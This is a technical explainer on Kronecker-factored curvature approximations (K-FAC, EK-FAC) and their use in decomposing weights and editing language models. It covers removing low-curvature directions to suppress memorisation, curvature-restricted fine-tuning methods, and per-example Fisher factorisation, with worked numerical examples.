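K-FAC assumes that products of activations are statistically independent of products of output gradients, although it is enough for them to be uncorrelated. The activations can still be correlated with one another, and so can the gradients. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) points out that the approximation is exact for a single data point, because the activations don't vary. It is usually inexact for many inputs. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact.

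They show that the error depends only on higher-order relationships among at least three of the four quantities. These relationships vanish if the activations and gradients are jointly normal. The result relies on sampling labels from the model, because the output gradients then average to zero on every input and so can't be correlated with the activations. Labels from the dataset don't guarantee this.

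The factorisation also lets a small sample show curvature in more directions. With 100 examples and one sampled label each, G and A can each have 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so K-FAC can show curvature in up to 10,000 directions instead of 100. The extra directions come from combining some examples' gradients with other examples' activations, so they are reliable only to the extent that the independence assumption holds.

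### Components that read one direction and write another

For a change ΔW to the layer, K-FAC predicts a rise in the behavioural loss of

½ tr(ΔWᵀ G ΔW A)

where tr again adds up the diagonal entries. If G is the identity matrix, this is SparseGPT's layer-wise loss apart from a constant. G adds information about how much each change in the layer's output matters to the final prediction.

Multiplying a weight change X by the K-FAC matrix gives GXA. Take an eigenvector u of G with eigenvalue λ, and an eigenvector v of A with eigenvalue μ. Then

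G(uvᵀ)A = (Gu)(Av)ᵀ = λμ uvᵀ

So uvᵀ is an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix, with curvature λμ. It has the same shape as W, and multiplying it by an activation vector a gives (vᵀa)u, which is the output direction u scaled by the component of a along v.

Every u pairs with every v, so a layer has exactly as many of these rank-one components as it has weights. They are all at right angles to one another and together form the curvature eigenbasis. If the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, the coefficients of W in this basis are

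C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, or C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and adding up the components C_ij u_i v_jᵀ gives W back. This rewriting loses nothing, even where K-FAC is a bad approximation. Only the curvatures attached to the components can be wrong.

### Steep components and costly components

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let A be the matrix from the two-weight network, with 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 9 for v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and 1 for v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Let G have 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors u₁ and u₂ are the two outputs. The weights are

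```
W ≈ | 1.77  −1.06 |
    | 2.26  −1.98 |
```

The last column of the table is the predicted rise in loss when we remove the component, ½λμC².

| Component | Curvature λμ | Share of the total | Coefficient C | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 36 | 72% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 9 | 18% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 | 8% | 2 | 8 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 | 2% | 3 | 4.5 |

The curvatures add up to 50, with one component accounting for 72% of the total and two for 90%. But removing the steepest component raises the loss by the same amount as removing the shallowest, and the component whose removal raises the loss most has only 8% of the curvature. Removing the component with 18% barely raises the loss because the network hardly uses it.

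Ranking by λμ shows where a small change of fixed size would do the most harm, whatever the current weights are. To predict the effect of an ablation, we also need the coefficient. Merullo and colleagues ranked components by λμ when they edited trained models, so their edits could remove components with large coefficients.

K-FAC predicts no interaction between components in this basis, so the increases in loss from removing them add up. Removing all four should raise the loss by 17.18, the sum of the last column. The increases from deleting single weights don't add up this way. With the same G and A, deleting only the top-left weight would raise the loss by about 31, more than deleting the whole matrix, and the four single-weight saliencies sum to about 65.

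### Correcting the eigenvalues

The independence assumption can put components in the wrong order. Suppose a layer handles two kinds of input separately. On half the inputs, a = (2, 0) and g is (2, 0) or (−2, 0) with equal probability. On the other half, a = (0, 1) and g is (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. G and A are then both diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so each component is a single weight.

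| Weight | K-FAC curvature | True curvature |
|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 4 | 8 |
| Second input to first output | 1 | 0 |
| First input to second output | 1 | 0 |
| Second input to second output | 0.25 | 0.5 |

K-FAC ranks two weights with no curvature above one that the layer uses. It averages the gradients and activations separately, which loses the information that the second input is never active when the first output affects the loss.

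George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, fix this error with a method called EK-FAC. They keep the K-FAC eigenvectors but replace each λμ with the average squared gradient along the component:

s_ij = E[(u_iᵀg)² (v_jᵀa)²]

In the example, this gives the true values of 8, 0, 0 and 0.5. Computing them takes another pass over the data, because the average must pair each example's gradient with that example's activations.

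George and colleagues also prove that the s_ij are the best eigenvalues for this basis, in that they minimize the sum of squared errors over all entries of the Fisher matrix. Rotating the matrix into the basis doesn't change that sum. After the rotation, the eigenvalues affect only the diagonal entries, which the s_ij match exactly. EK-FAC is therefore always at least as close to the Fisher matrix as K-FAC, though they note that its inverse may not be closer to the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

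EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it doesn't correct the error from ignoring interactions between components. This error can be large. For example, a layer might receive a = (2, 1) on half the inputs and a = (2, −1) on the other half, with g equal to a or −a with equal probability. G and A are then both diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. K-FAC and EK-FAC both give curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1, but the true eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0.

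One direction with zero true curvature raises the weight from the second input to the first output and lowers the weight from the first input to the second output by the same amount. The effects of these two changes on the loss are proportional to g₁a₂ and g₂a₁, which are always equal here, so they cancel. Yet K-FAC and EK-FAC both give this direction a curvature of 4. They also can't represent the steepest true eigenvector with a single component uvᵀ, because that eigenvector is proportional to the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, which has rank two, while uvᵀ has rank one.

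There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in real layers. George and colleagues plotted the correlations between gradients for 250 weights in a small digit-recognition network. The correlations were far weaker in the K-FAC basis than in the original weight coordinates, so the basis removes much of the interaction.

Heo and colleagues correct the directions too, in a method for compressing the gradients used to compute influence functions. The method first keeps more EK-FAC directions than it needs, measures how the training gradients vary jointly along them, and takes the principal components within the smaller space they span. They prove that, for a given number of directions, the corrected directions reconstruct the rescaled gradients at least as well as the leading EK-FAC directions do. Each corrected direction is a mixture of rank-one directions, so it usually no longer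 pairs a single input direction with a single output direction.

### Singular vectors and principal components

The singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a weight matrix W into a sum of rank-one components σpqᵀ, where σ is the size of each component. The p's are at right angles to one another, and so are the q's. The SVD needs no data and uses at most as many components as the layer has inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. But σ doesn't show whether inputs ever contain q or whether the rest of the network responds to p.

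Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LSVD*, a method for compressing models that process images and text, add this information before taking the SVD. In the notation used here, they decompose

G^½ W A^½

and undo the multiplications afterwards. Dropping a component with singular value σ then raises the K-FAC estimate of the loss by σ²/2, and no other approximation of the same rank has a lower estimated loss. In the two-by-two example, dropping the smaller component of the ordinary SVD costs about 1.24, whereas dropping the smaller component of the weighted SVD costs about 0.66. The weighted SVD is better for shrinking a particular matrix. The curvature eigenbasis doesn't depend on the current values of W except through their effect on the activations and gradients, so it can also describe directions that W does not yet use.

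The input half of the curvature eigenbasis consists of the eigenvectors v of A, which are the principal components of the activations, computed without subtracting the mean. Principal components alone show which input directions are large, and K-FAC multiplies their sizes by the importance of each output direction. However, every output direction shares the same v's, so the basis can't give each output its own set of input directions, even if the layer needs them.

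Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature eigenbasis with singular vectors in OLMo-2 7B, a language model. They measured the strength of activations along different directions for text the model recites word for word from its training data and for other text. At layer 22, activations from memorised text were on average 23.1% stronger along the bottom half of the curvature directions, while activations from other text were 26% stronger along the top tenth. The bands in between followed the same order. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text strongly in only a few places and did not show this ordering.

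This is good evidence that the curvature ordering is related to how the model handles different text, but weak evidence for the gradient half of the basis. The comparison used activations projected onto the eigenvectors of A, so gradients affected only the ranking of the directions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that singular vectors may partly align with the principal components, which would make the two bases similar, but they did not test this directly.

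### How wrong K-FAC is within a layer and across layers

Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with the exact Fisher matrix in a small digit-recognition network whose hidden layers had 20 neurons each. The approximation looked fairly accurate. The errors added up to 2,894.4, below the upper bound of 4,134.6 derived from the higher-order relationships. Both figures are absolute totals, so they don't measure the error relative to the size of the matrix.

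*Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) measured the relative errors of Kronecker-product approximations in both the matrix and its spectrum. Methods that fit Kronecker products more closely to the Fisher matrix had lower errors than K-FAC throughout training, and adding another Kronecker product helped. However, the eigenvectors of a sum of Kronecker products generally aren't rank-one components, so using a sum means losing the simple coordinate system.

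Hong divided the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC into the error from each step of the approximation. The two steps that use the Kronecker structure, from the layer's exact matrix to EK-FAC and from EK-FAC to K-FAC, accounted for about 70–78% of the gap at every network width. K-FAC differs from EK-FAC mostly because its eigenvalues are wrong. EK-FAC can't close the rest of the gap because its basis differs from the layer's true eigenvectors, and this difference is larger in deeper networks.

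EK-FAC's better eigenvalues don't always give better results. When Sindlinger and colleagues used influence functions to trace the behaviour of GPT-2-type models to training examples, EK-FAC didn't clearly improve on K-FAC, though their use of compressed gradients may have hidden some of the benefit.

Errors that differ between layers cause a separate problem. Wang and colleagues measured the ratio

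η = tr(F) / tr(G ⊗ A)

which compares a layer's total curvature with the K-FAC estimate. They used the empirical Fisher for F. A ratio above 1 means that K-FAC underestimates the average curvature, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates it. If each example contributes one outer product, η is the average of ‖g‖²‖a‖² divided by the product of the separate averages. It is then above 1 when large activations tend to occur with large gradients.

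In LLaVA-v1.5 7B, which answers questions about images, η for the query weights varied between attention heads. Across 32 layers, some heads had values near 1 and others had values from above 2 to nearly 3, even within the same layer. Suppose K-FAC predicts that removing a component from a head with η = 1 would raise the loss by 2, and that removing one from a head with η = 3 would raise it by 1. If the error is spread evenly within each head, the true increases are 2 and 3, so someone ranking components across heads by these predictions would remove the second component, even though removing the first would raise the loss less.

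Multiplying each head's scores by η would not reliably fix the error, because η is an average and doesn't show how the error is distributed among the components. Wang and colleagues instead rank components by an importance score calculated directly from gradients on sample data. EK-FAC also corrects the total. Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of F after a rotation, which doesn't change their sum, so η would be exactly 1 if we used the same gradients for both. EK-FAC can still misestimate an individual component's effect on the loss if components interact.

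None of these corrections restores the links between layers. In Martens and Grosse's small network, ignoring those links gave a rather poor approximation of the Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix but a reasonably good one of its inverse. Training methods use the inverse, so K-FAC can work well for training and still miss steep directions that change several layers together. Hong found that ignoring links between layers caused a smaller error than the Kronecker structure, but its share of the error grew with depth.

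### More features than dimensions

The components in a curvature eigenbasis are always at right angles to each other, but a network's features may not be. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with 1,000 inputs can have at most 1,000 input directions at right angles to each other, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

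Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose exactly one of them is active at a time, with activation vectors at equal angles:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If all three features are equally common, A is half the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the basis contains no information about the features. If f₁ is active on half the inputs and f₂ and f₃ on a quarter each, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first lies along f₁ but also responds to f₂ and f₃. The second responds equally strongly to f₂ and f₃, with opposite signs.

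No component responds to f₂ alone. Suppose part of the layer writes u₁ whenever f₂ is active, using the weights u₁f₂ᵀ. The basis represents these weights exactly, as −0.5 u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.87 u₁v₂ᵀ, but this splits one computation between two components that other computations can also use. If we removed every component that reads v₂, the layer would respond to f₂ and f₃ in the same way, so we can't use this method to remove the response to one and keep the response to the other.

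A large layer has millions of components, far more than it has dimensions, but they share the same limited set of input and output directions. Sparse decompositions of preconditioned gradients (gradients rescaled using the inverse curvature) do not require orthogonal directions, so each feature can have its own. However, the increase in loss from removing several directions is then no longer the sum of the increases from removing each one.

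## Removing low-curvature directions from trained models

A network can use low-curvature directions, so removing them from a layer can change what the network does. Merullo and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire removed low-curvature components from OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. The edited models reasoned about as well as before and could still answer questions about a text they were given, but they lost nearly all their ability to recite memorised passages. They also lost some facts and much of their ability to do arithmetic.

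### Keeping 60% of the curvature

Merullo and colleagues computed K-FAC matrices from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. In each weight matrix they edited, they ranked the components of the curvature eigenbasis by λμ. They kept the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the matrix's total curvature and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

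In the 7B model, they edited only layers 23, 24 and 25 out of 32. In each of these layers, they edited the two matrices that carry activations into the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token position separately.

Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean removing most of the components. In the four-component layer from the previous section, the steepest component has 72% of the curvature, so the rule would keep it and remove the other three. K-FAC predicts that this would raise the loss by 0.18 + 8 + 4.5 = 12.68, whereas removing only the steepest component would raise it by 4.5. The rule leads to the larger increase because it doesn't use the coefficients C.

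*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the study on the 1B model, proposes ranking components by λμC² instead. This is twice the predicted increase in loss from removing a component, so the ranking would be a useful comparison. However, the project lists only the results it expects from the original paper, with no measurements of its own.

### How much recitation the edit removed

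To find memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues searched Dolma, a collection of OLMo's training text, for places where the 7B model could predict 48 tokens in a row given the previous 64. They used half of the 1,000 passages to choose settings and the other half for testing. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete, none of which they had used to choose settings.

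They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. The singular-vector edit drops the smallest components of a matrix's singular value decomposition. The table gives the share of passages that each model recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Edit | Dolma passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
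|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | Small singular vectors removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B | Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | Low curvature removed | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | Small singular vectors removed | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B | Trained mask | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

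The trained mask suppressed memorised Dolma passages similar to its training examples well, but was much less effective on the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both, so it evidently affected something that many memorised passages share.

The 7B results give little reason to prefer curvature to singular vectors. The singular-vector edit did slightly better on Dolma passages and perplexity, and slightly worse on quotations. The curvature edit had a clear advantage only on the 1B model's quotations.

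Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would recite only about 3% of 48-token passages. Merullo and colleagues therefore also counted near matches, in which about three quarters of the tokens were right. These made up only 8.8% of the Dolma passages after the curvature edit, so most continuations had changed substantially. Even this measure may overstate how much the model forgot, because one early mistake can change the rest of a continuation. A quotation counts as recited after only eight correct tokens, so the higher figure for quotations doesn't mean that the model retained them better.

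Some of the memorised text was still recoverable after the edit. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompt, the average length of an exact match in the edited 7B model rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

The researchers also needed examples of memorised text to decide where to edit. They tried keeping 60% to 90% of the curvature in different groups of up to three layers, and used known memorised passages to see which settings worked. They could rank the components without such examples, but couldn't choose the layers from curvature alone. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer for the study, calls the method "not yet mature" and warns that its edits can be heavy-handed.

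### Images with the wrong labels

It is hard to say what a language model should produce in place of a memorised passage. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because a mislabelled image has a correct label that the network could give instead. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers on a dataset in which 10% of the images had random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The researchers then edited the MLPs in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

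| Edit | Mislabelled images given the memorised label | Mislabelled images given the true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Small singular vectors removed | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Low curvature removed | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This result is better evidence for curvature than the language-model results. Both edits removed the memorised labels equally well, but the curvature edit recovered more true labels and improved accuracy on new images by nearly five points. The network had apparently learned to recognise many of the mislabelled images correctly, but the low-curvature components were overriding the right answer. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

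In networks trained with more weight decay, memorised and ordinary images generally differed more in which directions they activated most strongly.

### Facts and arithmetic suffer more than logic

Merullo and colleagues compared the edited 7B model's scores with the original model's on a range of tasks. Its scores were 95–106% of the original's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, which supply a text containing the answer. They were 74–86% of the original's on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. The individual scores below are percentages.

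| Task | Original | Low curvature removed | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (closed-book facts) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

General damage probably doesn't explain this pattern, because the trained mask raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but left facts and arithmetic mostly intact. Merullo and colleagues' task tables don't include the singular-vector edit, so we can't tell whether removing small singular vectors would have the same effect.

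The score on multistep arithmetic, one of the 27 tasks in BigBench-Hard, fell to 40% of its original value, well below the 66–74% range for mathematics. The drop is hard to see in the BigBench-Hard average, which covers many logic puzzles and fell only from 49.9 to 47.5.

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Its accuracy in recalling facts hardly changed for some common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies.

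How strongly a task activated low-curvature directions partly predicted these losses. In the edited layers, memorised text activated the lower-curvature half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book questions did. Simple arithmetic produced activations more like those of memorised text.

Removing these directions could cause arithmetic errors for either of two reasons. The model may have memorised its arithmetic, or it may have a precise procedure for adding numbers that depends on directions most text doesn't use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about which explanation is right. In either case, the model was using directions that ranked lowest by curvature.

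### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, mislabelled 1–10% of a dataset, trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and found that high curvature identified the mislabelled examples. They measured the loss's curvature with respect to the input, but other work has found that the loss on memorised examples is also sharply curved with respect to the weights. A small change to the right weights can stop a network from reproducing a passage it had memorised word for word.

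Merullo and colleagues found memorisation at the other end of the spectrum because they averaged over many examples. For N examples, the curvature along a direction v is

vᵀFv = (1/N) Σₙ vᵀFₙv

where Fₙ is the Fisher matrix for example n alone. Take 1,000 examples and two directions. One has a curvature of 500 for a single memorised example and zero for the others, so its average is 0.5. The other has a curvature of 5 for every example, so its average is 5. The direction that is 100 times steeper for the memorised example is ten times flatter on average.

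Suppose the weights have a component of 0.2 along each direction. Removing the memorised example's direction raises that example's loss by ½ × 500 × 0.2² = 10, which would almost certainly stop the model from reciting it, but raises the average loss by only 0.01. Removing the shared direction raises every example's loss by 0.1, so the average also rises by 0.1, ten times the increase from removing the memorised example's direction.

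For the Fisher matrix, averaging over examples dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling in the average, which is less accurate because no example can contribute negative curvature to offset the contribution of a memorised one.

A direction can have low average curvature because the model uses it on only a few examples, even if the model depends on it completely for those examples. A direction that the model uses slightly on many examples can have the same average.

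### A partial replication in small networks

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small networks, where they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of a K-FAC approximation. They trained ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then edited one layer at a time, keeping only the component of its weights along the top Fisher eigenvectors.

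In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30% (guessing would give about 10%). In the last layer, keeping more eigenvectors raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so removing eigenvectors couldn't lower one without lowering the other. Merullo and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters.

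The choice of data for computing the Fisher matrix also mattered. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the top eigenvectors separated true from memorised labels well when they computed the matrix from correctly labelled images only, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. When they ranked directions from all the layers together, only the clean sample produced a separation.

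One possible reason is that memorised examples sometimes share directions. If 100 of our 1,000 examples had a curvature of 500 along the same direction, the average curvature along it would be 50, ten times that of the direction every example uses. Leaving those 100 examples out of the sample would reduce that average to zero, but researchers would have to know which examples the network memorised.

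Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. When the training data contained few rules, the models first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of that ability as they memorised the training ones. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in one MLP recovered roughly half of the performance on new rules lost since the best checkpoint. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block made the model worse.

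These experiments support the averaging explanation and show that the effect doesn't depend on K-FAC's errors. They don't test the results on facts and arithmetic. The main evidence for those results is still Merullo and colleagues' language-model experiments.

### Writing new facts into flat directions

Model editing aims to change particular facts or behaviours in a trained model without harming the rest. Two methods from 2026 make these changes along low-curvature directions. This seems hard to reconcile with Merullo and colleagues' finding that removing such directions damages a model.

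*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) computes K-FAC matrices on text that represents the abilities to be preserved. It then trains the model on new facts, but at each step it writes the gradient in the curvature eigenbasis, sets the high-curvature coefficients to zero and updates the weights with what is left. The researchers computed the K-FAC matrices on Wikipedia samples and made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. The table gives percentages. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlphaEdit is an earlier method that protects a layer's outputs on selected inputs.

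| Method | New answers correct, with context | New answers correct, without context | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

Here the model learned thousands of new answers and kept its mathematical ability. Results were less consistent on other datasets. On WikiBigEdit, when the prompt gave no question-answering context, the model got 28.4% of the new answers right after editing with CrispEdit and 73.9% after editing with AlphaEdit, though AlphaEdit again did more damage to the model's other abilities.

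*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the changes further than CrispEdit. CrispEdit allows any component whose product λμ is small, so a steep output direction can pair with a very flat input direction. CurvDelta requires both directions to come from the flat end of their matrices. CrispEdit also projects only the gradient, and Adam then rescales each weight's step, which can move the weights outside the permitted directions. If the only permitted direction is (2, −1), for example, Adam may move the weights along (1, −1) instead. CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the whole change to the weights.

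Xiao and colleagues measured curvature on 256 samples of web text, trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems, and then tested how much of its other knowledge remained. They used TriviaQA and NQ-Open to test factual recall and MMLU to test academic subjects. "Replay" means mixing some of the web text into the training data.

| Method | Mathematics (average) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
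| Original model | 0.0 | 64.4 | 26.6 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | 44.9 | 15.2 | 35.1 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 59.8 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 51.0 | 19.2 | 40.6 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 58.7 | 24.5 | 42.2 |

Both curvature methods protected the model's knowledge better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but neither protected it fully. Simple replay did about as well as CurvDelta or slightly better, except when the new skill was programming. In that case, CurvDelta averaged 40.5 on the new skill and 44.4 on the three knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 and 40.8 for replay.

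Xiao and colleagues ran a better test of whether curvature matters by making a model forget selected information. They compared changes along equal numbers of low-curvature, high-curvature and random directions. The low-curvature changes removed the most information and preserved the model's other abilities. The other two kinds of change reduced the model's general ability at the highest learning rate.

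### Adding to a direction and removing it

The apparent conflict may arise partly because the researchers measured curvature on different data, so a direction that was flat in one study may not have been flat in the other. This can't fully explain it, because Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia, which is not a mathematics dataset, yet their model kept its GSM8K score while Merullo and colleagues' model lost a third of its score.

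The size of the change probably matters more. Removing a component sets its coefficient C to zero, while an editing method can make many small changes. In the four-component layer, removing the three flattest components should raise the loss by 12.68, while adding 0.1 to each of their coefficients should raise it by only ½ × (9 + 4 + 1) × 0.1² = 0.07. Ikram and colleagues found that the model kept its abilities reasonably well when they protected only the top 50% of the curvature. That left them free to alter an even larger part of the spectrum than Merullo and colleagues had removed, though in a different model and different matrices.

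The choice of data still determines what an edit can damage without anyone noticing. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples, a step of 0.2 along the memorised example's direction would raise that example's loss by 10 but the average loss by only 0.01. An editing method that uses only the average loss would treat this direction as safe to edit. Benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU wouldn't reveal the damage either, because they don't test whether the model can still recite a rare passage. Researchers could check for this damage by editing a model with CrispEdit or CurvDelta and then running Merullo and colleagues' recitation tests on it.

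Xiao and colleagues used this dependence on data to make Llama 2 7B forget text from books. They restricted the weight changes to directions that were flat on the text they wanted to preserve. The model's score for reciting the unwanted text fell from 99.7 to 11.6, below the 14.2 of a model retrained without that text. Changing these directions therefore had a large effect on the memorised text, as Merullo and colleagues' results would suggest. It also lowered the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep from 69.1 to 55.8, while the retrained model scored 68.6.

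New facts also need protection from later edits. When edits arrive in batches, Ikram and colleagues add the activations and gradients from each batch to the K-FAC matrices before applying the next batch. A direction along which the loss was flat on Wikipedia text may no longer be flat once the sample includes the newly added facts.

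## Finding directions that only some inputs use

When researchers average curvature over a dataset, they dilute the directions that only a few inputs use. They can also lose track of which inputs use which direction, even if every direction is common. Suppose half of a network's inputs are sensitive only to weight changes along a = (1, 0), and the other half only to changes along b = (0.6, 0.8). The Fisher matrices for the two groups are aaᵀ and bbᵀ, and their average is

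```
F = | 0.68  0.24 |
    | 0.24  0.32 |
```

Its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2. Each group has these same curvatures along the two eigenvectors, so looking at curvature along them doesn't reveal that there are two groups. The eigenvectors can't match a and b because a and b are not at right angles.

The alternative is to keep each example's gradient or curvature separate and look for a small set of directions that recur. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried a simple version, gradient clustering. If a model relies on the same weights for two predictions, the gradients of the loss on those predictions should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Most clusters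 contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

Clustering puts each token in one group, which assumes the model uses only one mechanism to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". They found that predictions for most tokens improved at several points as model size increased, which suggests that several mechanisms contribute.

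### A Fisher matrix for every example

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, allow an example to use several directions at once. Their method, NPEFF, starts with the Fisher matrix for a single input x:

F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

This is the usual Fisher matrix without the average over inputs, so ½ δᵀF(x)δ predicts the effect of a small weight change δ on that input alone. NPEFF then approximates the matrices for all the examples with one shared set of directions h₁, h₂ and so on:

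F(xᵢ) ≈ Wᵢ₁ h₁h₁ᵀ + Wᵢ₂ h₂h₂ᵀ + …, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The coefficient Wᵢⱼ measures how much example i depends on direction hⱼ. The coefficients can't be negative, so each component can only add curvature. The directions don't have to be orthogonal, so a and b fit the matrices exactly in the two-group example.

The algorithm minimises the squared error over all matrix entries. Matena and Raffel first scale every example's matrix to the same size, since otherwise a few unusually sensitive examples would dominate. The algorithm then alternates between improving the directions by gradient descent and multiplying each coefficient Wᵢⱼ by

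hⱼᵀF(xᵢ)hⱼ / hⱼᵀF̂(xᵢ)hⱼ

where F̂ is the current approximation. If example i is twice as steep along hⱼ as the approximation says, its coefficient doubles. For the first 1,000 steps, the algorithm updates only the directions. Poor starting directions would drive the coefficients to zero, and no amount of multiplying would bring them back.

For a model with 360 million weights, each of these matrices would have about 130 quadrillion entries. Matena and Raffel therefore store only the gradients that make up each matrix, and compress each gradient to between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers using a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. To turn a compressed direction back into a change to the weights, they assume the direction involves relatively few weights and search for a sparse solution.

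### Testing the components

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks: judging whether a review is positive, choosing the topic of a question, identifying the purpose of a user's request, and answering trivia questions. The examples with the highest coefficients for a component often looked alike. For instance, one trivia component had its highest coefficients on questions about the year a famous person died.

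They then mixed these groups of top examples with random groups and asked people whether each group had a common theme. People found a theme for 78% of the topic components and 90% of the trivia components, but for only 3% and 1% of the random groups. The components clearly group similar inputs, but similar wording might explain some of that.

An automated test checked each component's top 16 examples. If a component reflects one of several influences on an answer, its top examples might share a correct label even though the model gives them different answers. The table shows the percentage of components whose top examples all received the same answer, and the percentage whose examples shared a correct label but not an answer. The "top answer only" version of NPEFF replaces the Fisher matrix with the gradient for the model's most likely answer.

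| Method | Reviews (2 labels): same answer | Reviews: same label only | Requests (151 labels): same answer | Requests: same label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 15.0 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| NPEFF, top answer only | 69.5 | 14.6 | 87.1 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 10.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

The gradient for the top answer contains nearly all the relevant information when there are two possible answers. When there are 151, that gradient mostly indicates which answer the model chose, so clustering inputs by gradient finds almost nothing except groups that share an answer. The full Fisher matrix contains much more information in this case.

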